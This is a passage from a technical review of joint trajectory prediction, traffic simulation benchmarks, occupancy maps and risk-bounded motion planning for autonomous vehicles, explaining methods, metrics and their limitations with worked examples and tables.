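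*FJMP* (2022) extends the idea to larger groups by drawing arrows from influencers to reactors. In its examples of left turns, it correctly identified the passing vehicle as the influencer and predicted that the other vehicle would turn behind it, while a version without arrows predicted an overly cautious turn. In other examples, it drew the arrows correctly but predicted the influencer's path wrongly, which made its forecast for the reactor wrong too. The arrows must not form a loop, so they cannot represent four drivers at a four-way stop, each waiting for the next.

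JFP (Joint Future Prediction), a model that Waymo researchers introduced in 2022, does without an order. It gives each road user several candidate paths and scores how well each pair of paths fits together. For two road users,

P(a, b) ∝ exp(s_A(a) + s_B(b) + c(a, b)),

where s_A and s_B rate the paths on their own and c rates their compatibility. If all four combinations in the crossing start out equally likely, a compatibility score of −7 for the two impossible ones reduces their combined probability from 50% to 0.1%.

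Pairwise scores cannot express every rule about larger groups. If a junction has room for any two of three waiting cars, every pair is compatible, but all three together are not. The method is also limited to its candidate paths, so if none of a driver's candidates slows down for a merging car, scoring cannot add that reaction.

### Sampling the future step by step or all at once

MotionLM, which Waymo researchers presented in 2023, treats movement somewhat as a language model treats text. It divides each path into short steps and chooses every step from a fixed vocabulary of small movements, or tokens. At each moment, it chooses a token for every road user based on all the tokens so far:

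P(future) = Πₜ Πₙ P(token of road user n at time t | all earlier tokens).

Road users choose independently within each moment but can react to one another's choices at the next. Both cars at the crossing could therefore edge forward before one gives way, as real drivers sometimes do. The product also gives the exact probability that the model assigns to each sequence of tokens. The chance of a broader event, such as a collision, still has to be estimated from many samples. A small error in an early step can also affect all the later ones. Simulators of whole traffic scenes use the same approach.

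MotionDiffuser (2023) uses diffusion to generate the paths of several road users together, so if one car crosses the junction in a sample, the other can wait. It can represent any number of modes, but each sample takes many passes through the network. Zhou and colleagues consider such heavy computation poorly suited to real-time use in a vehicle.

*Diverse Yet Consistent* (2026) adds a stage to joint diffusion that moves probability away from combinations of paths that are plausible individually but not together. *TrajFlow* (2025) replaces diffusion with flow matching, which needs only a few sampling steps, but it predicts each road user's paths separately and pairs them afterwards rather than predicting them jointly.

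How the required resources grow depends on what the model has to output. The counts below assume positions at 16 future moments and six candidate paths or futures.

| What the forecast contains | 2 road users | 10 road users | 30 road users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariances at each moment | 96 | 1,760 | 14,880 |
| Coordinates of six joint futures | 384 | 1,920 | 5,760 |
| Compatibility scores for all pairs of paths | 36 | 1,620 | 15,660 |
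| All combinations of separate paths | 36 | 60 million | 2 × 10²³ |

Of these representations, only the full list of combinations becomes impossible as the scene grows. The others stay small by leaving something out, and a list of six futures leaves out more as road users are added. With compatibility scores, some of the difficulty returns when a model computes probabilities, because an exact probability generally requires a sum over all the combinations. Models therefore approximate this sum or ignore pairs that hardly interact. With a sampler, the size of each joint future grows only in proportion to the number of road users, but the number of possible combinations grows much faster, so a fixed number of samples covers a shrinking share of them.

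### Errors per person and per scene

Researchers usually score several predicted futures by their closest match to what happened. The result depends on whether they look for that match separately for each road user or for the whole scene. If eₖₙ is the error of road user n's path in future k, the two measures for N road users are

error per road user = (1/N) Σₙ minₖ eₖₙ, and joint error = minₖ (1/N) Σₙ eₖₙ.

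Suppose a model predicts two futures for the crossing, one in which both cars go and one in which both wait. Whatever happens, each car's true path appears in one of them, so the error per road user is zero. The joint error averages 10 metres, because in either future one car's path is right and the other's is 20 metres off. A model that predicts only impossible futures can therefore get a perfect score when the error is measured per road user.

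In *Joint Metrics Matter*, Weng, Hoshino and colleagues (2023) tested published predictors on recordings of pedestrians, using 20 samples for the next 4.8 seconds. Joint errors were often about twice as large as errors per pedestrian, and the ranking of the predictors changed. They also retrained one predictor, AgentFormer, with an extra loss term that rewards the sample closest to what all the pedestrians did together.

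| Predictor | Average error per pedestrian | Average joint error |
|---|---|---|
| MemoNet | 21.9 cm | 42.8 cm |
| AgentFormer | 23.3 cm | 38.4 cm |
| AgentFormer with joint loss | 24.5 cm | 35.7 cm |

MemoNet is the most accurate of the three by the usual measure but the least accurate by the joint one. The joint loss lowered AgentFormer's joint error by 7% and slightly raised its error per pedestrian. Its effect on collisions was less clear. The share of pedestrians on colliding paths fell from 6.3% to 5.4% by one measure but rose from 14.8% to 15.9% by the other. In the recordings, the share is about 0.5%.

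The models are only partly responsible for the factor of two. The joint error can never be smaller than the error per road user, and it grows with the size of the crowd even for a perfect forecaster, because 20 samples cannot cover every combination of what 26 people might do. MemoNet's joint error was 2.8 times its error per pedestrian in the densest scene, which had about 26 people, but only 1.2 times in the emptiest, which had 1.4 on average. Joint errors are therefore useful for comparing models on the same scenes, but less useful for judging how well any one model captures interaction.

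### Results on the interactive benchmark

Driving researchers adopted joint measures earlier, largely because of Waymo's benchmark. In Waymo's *Interaction Prediction* challenge, a model can predict up to six joint futures for each pair of road users, with a confidence for each future. The prediction is a miss if none of these futures places both road users close enough to their true positions. The allowed distances vary with the road users' speed and with how far ahead the forecast extends.

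The main score, soft mean average precision (soft mAP), also uses the confidences. Waymo sorts the predicted futures from many scenes by confidence and measures how consistently those that match the truth rank above those that do not. A perfect model would score 1.

Early progress was mostly in reducing distance errors. Lin and colleagues compared models by the final error of their best joint future, averaged over forecasts of 3, 5 and 8 seconds. This error was 2.83 metres for M2I and 2.19 metres for Scene Transformer. GameFormer, which models drivers as players in a game who respond to each other, reached 1.94 metres. Lin and colleagues reduced this to 1.91 metres by first predicting 64 varied paths for each road user and then using them to guide a joint forecast.

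The 2025 challenge brought a larger improvement. Zhou and colleagues won it with Parallel ModeSeq, which predicts six joint futures directly. Sun, Yue and colleagues (2025) came second with *IMPACT*, which predicts drivers' intentions and the stretches of lane they will occupy before predicting their paths. The table also includes an entry related to *Future-Interactions-Aware Trajectory Prediction via Braid Theory* (2026), which trains a predictor of separate paths to recognise how those paths will weave around each other.

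| Model | Soft mAP | Miss rate | Final error of the best joint future |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parallel ModeSeq | 0.298 | 38% | 1.69 m |
| *IMPACT* | 0.272 | 43% | 2.27 m |
| *TrajFlow* | 0.259 | 42% | 2.15 m |
| Separate paths with braid prediction | 0.192 | 48% | 2.09 m |
| Waymo's baseline | 0.069 | 78% | 5.03 m |

*Parallel ModeSeq* (Zhou, Hu and colleagues, 2025) avoids pairing separate forecasts because there would be too many combinations. Many leading predictors start from 64 typical movements for each road user, so two road users alone would have 4,096 combinations. The network instead puts its six futures in order and lets each one depend on those before it, which discourages duplicates. If several futures match the truth, training improves only the earliest and lowers the confidence of the others, even if one of those is closer. Training also penalises the network when it gives a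 wrong future more confidence than the right one, or nearly as much.

This training rule improves the confidences but makes the predicted paths somewhat less accurate in distance. In a test on separate forecasts, it raised mAP from 0.409 to 0.420 but also raised the final error of the best path from 1.15 to 1.19 metres. The complete joint model still had the lowest error in the challenge. It takes about 48 milliseconds per scene, fast enough for use in a vehicle.

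Two-vehicle prediction remains hard even for the winning model, whose six futures missed 28% of vehicle pairs, 36% of pairs with a pedestrian and 49% of those with a cyclist. Joint training makes consistent futures more likely, but in 19% of all cases, one of the two predicted road users in the model's highest-confidence future overlapped with the other or with another object in the scene.

According to Waymo's *Challenges* page, the company is not holding a formal contest in 2026, though the leaderboards remain open. Waymo revised its metrics in 2024, so mAP scores from before and after the change may not be comparable.

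### Why the best of six says little about probabilities

The distance to the best future does not depend on the confidences. For the crossing, a model that gives the two possible outcomes 50% each has the same error as one that gives them 99% and 1%. The error also stays the same if the other four futures are absurd. In the comparison by Lin and colleagues, GameFormer and another model, MTR++, had almost the same final error (1.94 and 1.95 metres), but their mAP scores were 0.138 and 0.233.

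Soft mAP uses only the order of the confidences, which Waymo does not require to add up to one. Squaring every confidence would therefore leave the score unchanged, even though it would turn a stated 10% into 1%. A planner that weighs the chance of a collision against the drawbacks of braking needs the confidence values themselves.

This scoring rule works worst for rare events, because it rewards models for ignoring unlikely dangers. If a driver runs a red light in one scene out of a thousand, a model that never predicts this loses accuracy in that scene, but can use the freed prediction for a second version of something common in the other 999. *Long-term Traffic Scene Prediction via Polynomial Representations in Autonomous Driving* (2026) observes that scoring rules influence what models learn to prioritise.

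An engineer could calibrate the confidences on recorded scenes. Rescaling the six confidences to add up to 100% would overstate them, because even the 2025 winner's futures include a match in only 62% of cases. The forecast also needs to account for the other 38%, for instance by stating the probability that none of the six futures will happen.

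## Whole traffic scenes: simulated futures and maps of occupied space

Six joint futures may be enough for two vehicles at a junction, but not for a street with dozens of cars, cyclists and pedestrians. Researchers represent such scenes in two main ways. They simulate the whole scene many times, keeping track of every road user, or they map the chance that each patch of ground will be occupied, without tracking who or what occupies it.

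### Simulating a scene step by step

*The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge* (Montali, Lambert and colleagues, 2023) introduced the main public test of simulated traffic. Entrants receive a map and 1.1 seconds of recorded movement for each of about 45,000 test scenes and produce 32 futures per scene. Each future lasts 8 seconds and gives ten positions per second for each of up to 128 road users, including the automated vehicle that recorded the scene.

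Engineers want such simulators so they can test new driving software before it reaches the street. Replaying recorded traffic isn't enough, because the recorded drivers can't react when the automated vehicle does something new. Montali and colleagues note that replayed drivers seem too aggressive because they never give way, while simple rule-based drivers are too accommodating.

The challenge therefore requires simulation in a closed loop:

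1. The program reads the positions of all road users so far.
2. One model draws the automated vehicle's next position, and another draws everyone else's.
3. The program adds the new positions to the history and repeats the procedure until it reaches 8 seconds.

According to Waymo's *Sim Agents* page, the automated vehicle's model and the model of the surrounding traffic must generate their outputs independently at each step, given the history. Engineers could then replace the automated vehicle's model with new software and keep the simulated traffic.

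Errors can build up because the model continues from positions it generated itself. If a simulated car drifts slightly out of its lane, its next step starts from a situation that is rare in the recordings. In 2023, the path predictor Wayformer, running the same future 32 times, scored 0.575 when it replanned twice a second but only 0.338 when it replanned ten times a second. Montali and colleagues found that other models trained only on recorded histories also needed to replan infrequently.

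Newer simulators are also trained on their own output. *Apollo World* (2026) describes training a model in three stages, first on recorded motion, then on histories the model has generated, and finally with penalties for collisions. CAT-K, a widely used method from 2025, takes the model's most likely next movements, picks the one that ends closest to the recorded path, and continues training from there.

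Simulated futures can also become inconsistent over time. If a program chooses again at every step which possibility each driver is following, it may join parts of incompatible futures. *Hi-FLoop* (Fan and Han, 2026) avoids this by generating eight possible futures for the whole scene at the start. It then selects one and keeps all road users on it for 16 half-second steps, adjusting only the details. Over 8 seconds, the scene future that ended closest to the truth had an average error of 2.05 metres. When each road user could take its best path from a different future, the error was 0.88 metres.

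### How the challenge measures realism

A recording shows only one of the things that could have happened. The challenge therefore checks how probable the recorded behaviour is among the simulated futures, using three groups of features:

- **Motion:** speed, acceleration, and the equivalent measures for turning.
- **Interaction:** distance to the nearest object, time until a collision at constant speed, and whether a collision occurs.
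- **Map:** distance to the road edge, leaving the road, and, since 2025, running a red light.

For a feature such as speed, the program pools one road user's values from all 32 futures and all 80 moments and sorts them into bins. For each recorded value, it then finds the share of simulated values in the same bin. The likelihood for that feature is the geometric mean of these shares. If a driver kept to one speed and half the simulated values fall in the bin containing that speed, the likelihood is 0.5. The final score is a weighted average over features and scenes. Published totals match weights of 20% for motion, 45% for interaction and 35% for the map.

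Pooling the moments means a simulated driver need not brake at exactly the same time as the recorded one. But it also hides timing errors, which can decide whether two cars collide. Exact copies of the recordings scored only 0.722 under the 2023 rules, so a score below 1 does not necessarily mean the simulation is poor.

Most of the score also does not measure whether road users' movements are compatible. Shuffling each driver's 32 paths among the 32 futures would not change the motion and map features, which carry 55% of the weight, even though many of the resulting scenes would make no sense. Only the interaction features could reveal the problem.

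### The leading entries

SMART-R1 won the 2025 contest with a score of 0.7855. *TrajTok* (Zhang, Jia and colleagues, 2025) came second with 0.7852, and the fifteenth entry scored 0.7776. *AutoWorld* (Pourkeshavarz, Liu and Rhinehart, 2026) later reported a score of 0.7865 under the same rules. The table uses the comparison from *AutoWorld* and adds a baseline from *Controllable Sim Agents with Behavior Latents* (2026).

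| Simulator | Realism | Main idea |
|---|---|---|
| AutoWorld | 0.7865 | Forecasts occupied space from laser scans, then generates paths by diffusion |
| DecompGAIL | 0.7864 | Trains against a network that tries to tell simulated from real driving |
| SMART-R1 | 0.7858 | Puts reinforcement learning between two rounds of supervised training |
| RLFTSim | 0.7857 | Uses the realism score itself as the reward |
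| TrajTok | 0.7852 | Improves the vocabulary of movements |
| SMART with CAT-K | 0.7846 | Practises on its own histories |
| SMART | 0.7814 | Picks each half-second movement from a fixed vocabulary |
| Constant velocity | 0.3985 | Keeps every road user's speed and direction unchanged |

SMART works much like the token models for pairs of vehicles, and several other entries build on it. *Advancing Multi-agent Traffic Simulation via R1-Style Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (2025) describes the version that won in 2025.

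TrajTok changes only SMART's vocabulary and how training treats movements close to the correct one. It divides the area a road user can reach in half a second into small cells and drops those that contain only stray data points. It also adds empty cells whose neighbours are well used, so the model can produce some movements that never appear in the recordings. Each selected cell gets one movement, and the vocabulary has 8,040 movements for vehicles. Mirroring the data makes left and right turns symmetrical.

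In *RLFTSim*, Ahmadi, Schofield and colleagues (2026) turn a score for a group of futures into a reward for each one by removing one future at a time and measuring how much the group's score changes. Their own paper gives a higher total, 0.7867, because they assume a perfect traffic-light score for every model. They estimate a standard error of about 0.0003 on the validation scenes, so the order of the top few entries is uncertain. They also suggest that the scores may have levelled off partly because of flaws in the metric.

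### Why realism does not settle the chance of a crash

The formula can score a wrong crash rate higher than the true one. Suppose one scene in 10,000 ends in a crash, and the collision feature is a single yes or no for each scene. The likelihood is then the share of simulated futures that agree with the recording. If the true crash rate is p and the simulated rate is q, the average likelihood is (1 − p)(1 − q) + pq.

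| Simulated crash rate | Average likelihood |
|---|---|
| Never | 0.9999 |
| 1 in 10,000, the true rate | 0.9998 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.9989 |

A simulator without crashes scores higher than one with the correct crash rate, because the challenge averages the likelihoods over scenes. Averaging their logarithms instead would be a proper scoring rule and would favour the correct rate. The differences in score are also tiny. Collisions had 2/11 of the weight in 2023, so making crashes ten times too common would have lowered the total score by less than 0.0002.

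The recordings contain too few crashes to settle the matter. The test scenes total about 100 hours, and some overlap. At the rate Cheng and colleagues estimated for human drivers, we would expect less than one safety violation in all the test scenes, even with 100 drivers in each. Montali and colleagues acknowledge that the data have few examples of rare driving situations and suggest recording more close calls or generating difficult starting situations.

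Simulated crashes are far more common than real ones, mostly because the models make mistakes. In *Bridging Local Observation and Global Simulation in Closed-Loop Traffic Modeling*, Wang, Xiang and colleagues (2026) measured a collision rate of 5.5% for SMART and 4.7% for SMART with CAT-K, but their realism scores were almost equal (0.7630 and 0.7647). Using fixed rules to steer the second model away from bad actions reduced collisions to 4.2% but also lowered realism to 0.7611. Ahmadi and colleagues likewise found that rewarding a model for avoiding collisions and staying on the road slightly lowered its realism. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026), SMART had the best realism score despite colliding more often than agents that learned mainly by driving among copies of themselves.

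Some mistakes arise because the recordings have a limited view. A driver may have braked for an obstacle that the recording car could not see, so the model learns to stop for no reason. Wang and colleagues trained a second network to judge each candidate movement using the whole simulated scene. This cut collisions by 31% without retraining the simulator.

Some entrants in 2023 deleted simulated futures that contained a collision, but this creates a different error. Real drivers are sometimes distracted and crash, so a simulator without any crashes leaves out part of real traffic. Montali and colleagues warn that this filtering can also remove crashes the automated vehicle caused, making its software look safer than it is.

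AutoWorld pushes its samples apart to cover more possibilities, so the share of sampled futures containing an event may differ from the model's probability for it. Pourkeshavarz and colleagues can also steer a simulated driver towards the automated vehicle, and produced the intended collision in 42% of such runs on another dataset, nuPlan. This helps engineers find weaknesses in driving software, but does not measure how often the dangerous situation would arise.

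### Attaching error estimates to sampled scenes

Models that simulate futures usually don't indicate how wrong each one may be. Capellera, Rubio and colleagues (2025) tried to add this information in *Unified Uncertainty-Aware Diffusion for Multi-Agent Trajectory Modeling* with U2Diff, a diffusion model that generates all the paths in a scene together. They tested it on basketball, American football and soccer rather than road traffic.

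At each step, U2Diff predicts the noise to remove and a standard deviation for that noise. It carries this standard deviation through the later steps to get one for every player's position at every moment. The calculation starts at step 30 of 50 because the earliest samples are too noisy to give useful estimates. A second network then ranks 20 sampled scenes by their expected error.

The main forecasting test of U2Diff used professional basketball, with ten players and a ball. The model was given 2 seconds of play and predicted the next 4. The best of its 20 whole scenes had an average error of 1.48 metres, compared with 1.63 metres for LED, an earlier diffusion model. LED was slightly better when each player's best path could come from a different scene (0.81 against 0.85 metres), so U2Diff's advantage was in predicting paths that fit together.

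Picking the top-ranked scene instead of a random one reduced the average error from 2.01 to 1.82 metres, about a third of the improvement that always picking the best scene would have brought. The second network's outputs add up to one, and Capellera and colleagues call them error probabilities. But the network is trained only to rank the scenes correctly, so a planner cannot use its outputs as the probability that each scene will happen.

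The standard deviations were too small, so regions meant to contain 95% of the players' true positions contained only 77%. Some misses are unavoidable when each region surrounds a single sample, since a region around a sample in which a player runs left should not contain the true position if the player actually runs right. But even the regions around the sample closest to the truth contained only 86%.

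### A map of occupied space

An occupancy grid divides the ground into cells and gives the probability that each cell will be occupied at each future moment. If a car may turn either way, the grid can put probability on both roads and none on the divider between them, where a Gaussian would put some.

In *Rules of the Road*, Hong, Sapp and Philbin (2019) made an early comparison of the two. Their network took an overhead view of the lanes, traffic lights and other road users, and predicted one vehicle's position for each of the next 5 seconds. For each second, one version produced a Gaussian, another a mixture of Gaussians, and a third a grid of 64 × 64 cells, each about 0.8 metres wide. They trained the network on nearly 73,000 short recordings from San Francisco and tested it on intersections that were not in the training data.

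| Forecast 5 seconds ahead | Average error | Within 1 metre |
|---|---|---|
| Single Gaussian | 2.99 m | 34% |
| Mixture, most likely path | 4.17 m | 19% |
| Grid, most likely path | 3.23 m | 42% |
| Mixture, best of five paths | 2.54 m | 32% |
| Grid, best of five paths | 1.39 m | 56% |

The single Gaussian had a lower average error than the grid's most likely path but was close to the truth less often, as we would expect if its mean sometimes lay between two possible routes. With five paths, the grid did much better than the mixture, which produced some implausible samples. These errors are distances, so they do not show whether the cells' probabilities were right.

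Hong and colleagues' grid covers each second separately, so it does not show how positions at 2 seconds connect to those at 3 seconds. To get paths from it, their program searches for a chain of probable cells and penalises sudden changes in velocity.

Their grid describes one vehicle, so its probabilities at each moment add up to one. A whole scene can instead use one shared grid, which gives the probability that each cell is occupied by at least one road user. The shared grid stays the same size however many road users are present, but it doesn't show which road user is in which cell.

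In 2022, Reza Mahjourian and colleagues at Waymo restored some of this information with occupancy flow fields. Each cell also gets an arrow that points back to where its occupant was one time step earlier. A program can follow these arrows back, step by step, to trace a future occupant to a vehicle on the road now. Backward arrows suit an uncertain future better than forward ones because a car that may turn left or right would need two forward arrows from one cell, whereas each possible destination needs only one arrow back.

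### Two patches at 50%

Suppose a map gives two patches of road a 50% chance each of being occupied. At least three situations fit it.

| Situation | Both patches clear | Exactly one occupied | Both occupied |
|---|---|---|---|
| One car that will be in one patch or the other | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Two cars that decide independently | 25% | 50% | 25% |
| Two cars that both come or both stay away | 50% | 0% | 50% |

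An automated vehicle that must cross both patches has a 0%, 25% or 50% chance of a clear path. If it needs only one free patch as an escape route, the chances are 100%, 75% and 50%. The best plan can therefore differ even when the map is the same, as with the tumour boundary.

Flow arrows identify the first situation, because both patches lead back to the same car, but they cannot distinguish the other two from each other. They also fail at the narrow crossing where exactly one of two cars goes first, because the arrows lead back to two different cars and the map does not rule out both entering. If one car might reach a cell from the west and another from the south, a single arrow cannot show both origins.

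The same gap affects the risk along a whole path. If a path crosses ten cells, each with a 5% chance of being occupied, the chance that at least one is occupied is 40% if the cells are independent. It could be as low as 5% if the cells are always occupied together, or as high as 50% if no two are ever occupied at once.

Sampling complete maps avoids this problem. AutoWorld first samples sequences of occupied cells, without identifying any road user, and each sequence is one consistent future. A second model then generates individual paths that match the sampled sequence. In a test on interactive scenes, removing the occupancy model lowered the realism score from 0.7746 to 0.7472, so occupancy maps and individual paths can complement each other.

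### What a planner can do with each

The table compares the challenge's 32 simulated futures with a shared map in the format of *Rules of the Road*.

| | Simulated futures | Shared occupancy map |
|---|---|---|
| Size | Up to 327,680 positions | 20,480 probabilities, or 61,440 numbers with flow |
| More road users | Size grows in proportion | Size stays the same |
| Larger area | Size stays the same | Size grows with the area |
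| Rare events | Usually missing from 32 samples | Can have small probabilities, if the model has learned them |
| Reactions to the planner | Included at every step | Missing, unless the model makes a new map for each plan |

These counts are only a rough guide to how much computation each method needs, which also depends on the networks. Another disadvantage of simulation is that its steps must run one after another, while a network can produce the maps for all future moments at once.

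A planner can use a map quickly by looking up the cells its vehicle would cover. With simulated futures, it has to count how many contain a collision, and 32 futures are too few for a safety decision. Even if none of the 32 contains a collision, the probability of one in the simulator could still be as high as 9%, at 95% confidence. Showing that this probability is below 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 collision-free futures for each plan under consideration.

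Simulation is more useful when the plan itself changes what others do, such as when the automated vehicle edges into a gap so that another driver makes room. But the challenge hardly tests this, since entrants also control the automated vehicle. Pourkeshavarz and colleagues tested it on nuPlan by letting separate planning software drive the automated vehicle. The vehicle collided with AutoWorld's simulated traffic in 10% of cases with a rule-based planner and 13% with a learned one, so the simulated traffic still often reacted wrongly or too late.

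Engineers can check a map's calibration more easily than a simulation's estimate of the chance of a crash. They still need many separate scenes, because one unexpected turn can make dozens of neighbouring cells wrong at once. Even a well-calibrated map may give the wrong risk for a whole path, so some planners instead use regions with a stated chance of containing every nearby road user.

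## Planning around people and cars: regions with a stated chance of being right

A motion planner uses forecasts of other road users to choose the vehicle's steering and acceleration. Several times a second, it searches for the path with the lowest total penalty for things such as lost progress, harsh braking and distance from the intended route. The vehicle must be physically able to follow the path, and the path must keep clear of other road users. The vehicle carries out the first part of the plan, then the planner starts again with new forecasts. Engineers call this model predictive control.

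No useful path is safe against everything other road users could do, so planners accept a small chance of failure. Some calculate that chance from a formula for the forecast's distribution. Others draw a region around each forecast position, sized according to the predictor's past errors, and keep the vehicle out of it.

### Chance constraints

A chance constraint limits the probability that a plan breaks a safety rule:

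P(g(x, Y) ≥ 0) ≥ 1 − ε.

Here x is the planned path and Y is the uncertain positions of the other road users. The safety margin g is negative in a collision, and ε is the accepted chance of failure.

Checking this rule generally takes an integral over all possible positions, for every path the planner considers. With a Gaussian, the calculation is short. If the vehicle only has to stay behind a straight line, such as the rear edge of the car ahead, the margin is a weighted sum of Gaussian numbers and is therefore Gaussian too. The constraint becomes

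mean of g ≥ z · standard deviation of g,

where a standard normal number is larger than z with probability ε. If the forecast gap has a standard deviation of 0.5 metres, the average gap must be at least 0.8 metres for ε = 5%, 1.5 metres for 0.1% and 2.8 metres for 10⁻⁸. The last figure is not trustworthy, given how badly the Gaussian described rare events in the motorway tests by Cheng and colleagues.

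A whole path needs one constraint for each road user at each time step. Planners usually rely on Boole's inequality, under which the chance of at least one failure is no greater than the sum of the separate chances. Splitting a 5% allowance equally across two cars and eight time steps leaves 0.31% for each constraint, which raises z from 1.64 to 2.73.

### Mixtures and unknown shapes

A driver at a junction may go straight or turn. In *Chance-Constrained Trajectory Planning with Multimodal Environmental Uncertainty*, Ren, Ahn and Kamgarpour (2022) represent such options with a mixture of Gaussians, one per option. The planner applies the Gaussian rule to each option k with its own allowance εₖ, chosen so that Σₖ πₖεₖ = ε, where πₖ is the option's probability. They gave every option the same allowance because searching for the best allowances took much longer and hardly improved the plans.

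They tested the planner on two intersections from nuScenes, using paths sampled from a prediction network. The planner found an acceptable path at both intersections when it used a mixture of Gaussians for each car, but at neither when it used a single Gaussian. On 100,000 new predictions, the basic version broke the safety rule in 0.05% of cases at one intersection and 0.33% at the other, far below the permitted 5%. These predictions came from the same network, so the test shows that the planner handles a given forecast correctly, but not that real drivers behave as forecast.

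A chance constraint limits the probability of a collision but not its severity, so a scrape counts the same as a head-on crash. Ren and colleagues therefore also limited the conditional value at risk, which is the average size of the violation in the worst fraction ε of cases. This limit, combined with an allowance for errors in the estimated means and covariances, cut the average overlap in a violation from 4.5 to 1.0 centimetres at the first intersection. But the combined version took 4.25 seconds to plan a 4-second path, which is too slow for driving.

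Wang, Jasour and Williams (2020) drop the assumption that each option is Gaussian in *Non-Gaussian Chance-Constrained Trajectory Planning for Autonomous Vehicles under Agent Uncertainty*. They draw an ellipse around the planned vehicle and cover the other vehicle with circles. The margin then depends on squared distances, so its distribution has no simple formula even when the positions are Gaussian. Their planner calculates only the margin's mean and variance and applies an inequality that holds for every distribution of a given type. The table shows how many standard deviations above zero the mean margin must be under each assumption.

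| What the engineer assumes about the margin | 1 failure in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 2.3 | 3.1 | 5.6 |
| One peak, symmetric | 4.7 | 15 | 4,714 |
| One peak | 6.6 | 21 | 6,667 |
| Finite mean and variance only | 9.9 | 32 | 10,000 |

Avoiding the Gaussian assumption has little downside when the allowed risk is 1 in 100, but makes planning impossible when it is 1 in 100 million. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their bounds can be too cautious. They also prove that bounding each component of a mixture separately is never worse than bounding the whole mixture at once, and is almost always better.

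Wang and colleagues tested the planner on a simulated U-turn near other vehicles, with 50 time steps of 0.1 seconds. One setting allowed a 0.05% risk per step, or at most 2.5% over the whole path. Across 2,000 runs, the planner took an average of 12.9 milliseconds, which is fast enough for driving. It found a path more often when they cut off the forecasts at two standard deviations, a crude way to represent physical limits on where a car can be. They wrote these forecasts by hand, so the experiments test the planner's speed and behaviour but not its safety in traffic.

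### Conformal planning

*Safe Planning in Dynamic Environments using Conformal Prediction* (Lindemann, Cleaveland and colleagues, 2022) applies split conformal prediction to recorded paths to avoid assumptions about the distribution. To keep the chance of failure over T time steps below δ, it takes the following steps.

1. Train any path predictor on some of the recordings and set aside K others for calibration.
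2. For each calibration recording and each future time, measure the distance between the predicted and the actual position. If there are several pedestrians, keep only the largest error among them.
3. For each future time, sort the K errors and take the one with rank (K + 1)(1 − δ/T), rounded up, as the radius.
4. Plan a path that stays at least this radius, plus a fixed safety distance, away from every predicted position. Make the first move, predict again and repeat.

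If the planner finds a path at every step, the whole run is safe with probability at least 1 − δ. Replanning helps because the proof then requires only the next step's regions to be right, and these are small.

In the first experiment, a simulated robot moved among three pedestrians for 20 steps with δ = 5%. The regions drawn at the start contained all three pedestrians at every step in 498 of 500 test recordings, or 99.6%, above the required 95%. Replanning reduced the average score of the robot's path, where lower is better, from 414 to 367.

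The second experiment put a car at an intersection with four pedestrians in CARLA, a driving simulator. The car broke the safety rule in one of 100 runs. This result is encouraging, but the setup departed from the theory in several ways. The researchers let the planner break the distance rule, with a penalty, when it could not find an acceptable path. They also used the smallest radius found for each look-ahead time, and divided the error over 30 steps although each run had 60.

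A pedestrian can leave a 95% region without coming near the car, so the crash rate may be much lower than δ, which is 5% here. The method does not estimate how much lower.

### What it costs to cover a whole path

If δ is divided equally over the T time steps, the radius is finite only if the number of recordings, K, is at least T/δ − 1, because the rank in step 3 cannot exceed K. Scoring each path by its largest error at any time reduces this minimum to 1/δ − 1, because each path then needs only one comparison.

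| What the regions must contain | Permitted failure | Fewest calibration paths |
|---|---|---|
| A path at 20 times, one maximum score | 5% | 19 |
| A path at 20 times, error split equally | 5% | 399 |
| Ten people's paths at 20 times, error split equally over people and times | 5% | 3,999 |
| A path at 20 times, one maximum score | 10⁻⁸ | about 100 million |
| A path at 20 times, error split equally | 10⁻⁸ | about 2 billion |

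One hundred million separate 10-second recordings add up to about 32 years. The recordings would have to match the traffic the vehicle will meet, so changes in roads or driving habits could make the early ones useless. With the minimum number of recorded paths, the radius equals the largest error in the data, so a single freak event would determine it. Conformal prediction can therefore support a 95% or 99% region, but it cannot show on its own that a vehicle meets the 10⁻⁸ target proposed by Cheng and colleagues.

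The equal split also makes the regions larger than necessary, because errors at different times tend to occur in the same runs. A pedestrian who turns unexpectedly is usually away from the predicted position at all later times as well. If errors at the 20 times were independent, regions with 99.75% coverage each would all hold in 95.1% of runs, close to the 95% target. If the errors all occurred in the same runs, the regions would all hold in 99.75% of runs. For the robot among pedestrians, each radius was the fifth-largest of 2,000 errors, whereas a single score per path would have used the hundredth-largest.

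### Weighted maxima and copulas

A plain maximum score has a different fault. Predictions get worse with time, so the largest error usually occurs at the last step. If that error sets a radius of 1 metre, the region for the next eighth of a second also gets a radius of 1 metre. Cleaveland, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Prediction Regions for Time Series using Linear Complementarity Programming*, correct this by weighting the errors:

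R = max(α₁R₁, …, α_T R_T).

Here R_t is the error at time t. If C is the conformal quantile of R, the radius at time t is C/α_t, so a large weight on an early time makes the region at that time small. A program finds the weights that sum to one and minimize C on one set of paths, then calibrates C on another set. Using the same paths for both would break exchangeability, because the weights would already be fitted to the calibration errors.

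On simulated pedestrians, 50 paths were enough to choose the weights. With a target of 95%, average coverage was 95.6% with the chosen weights and 99.5% with the equal split, and the chosen weights gave much smaller regions. For the altitude of a simulated F-16 fighter jet, coverage was 95.3% and 99.3%. The regions shrank more for the pedestrians, which Cleaveland and colleagues suggest is because the pedestrian errors have longer tails.

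Sun and Yu (2022) use ranks instead of weights in *Copula Conformal Prediction for Multi-step Time Series Forecasting*. They use one half of the calibration paths to turn each error into its rank among errors at the same future time. On the other half, they look for one rank limit per time such that at least 90% of paths stay below all the limits at once. They then convert these limits back into radii. When large errors at different times occur in the same few paths, the limits can be tighter than if the allowed 10% of misses were split equally across times.

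For 3-second forecasts on Argoverse, a collection of real vehicle paths, the regions had about a third of the area of those from the equal split. Coverage was 90.2%, compared with 98.8% for the equal split and a target of 90%. For simulated drones, the volume fell by nearly half. Sun and Yu caution that their method needs plenty of data because it calibrates twice. On COVID-19 case counts with only 100 calibration series, coverage fell below the target in one of three trials.

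Planners do not always adopt these improvements. *Heterogeneous Predictor-based Risk-Aware Planning with Conformal Prediction in Dense, Uncertain Environments* (2025) calibrates a separate radius for each of several predictors, but still divides the permitted error equally over time.

### When people react to the robot

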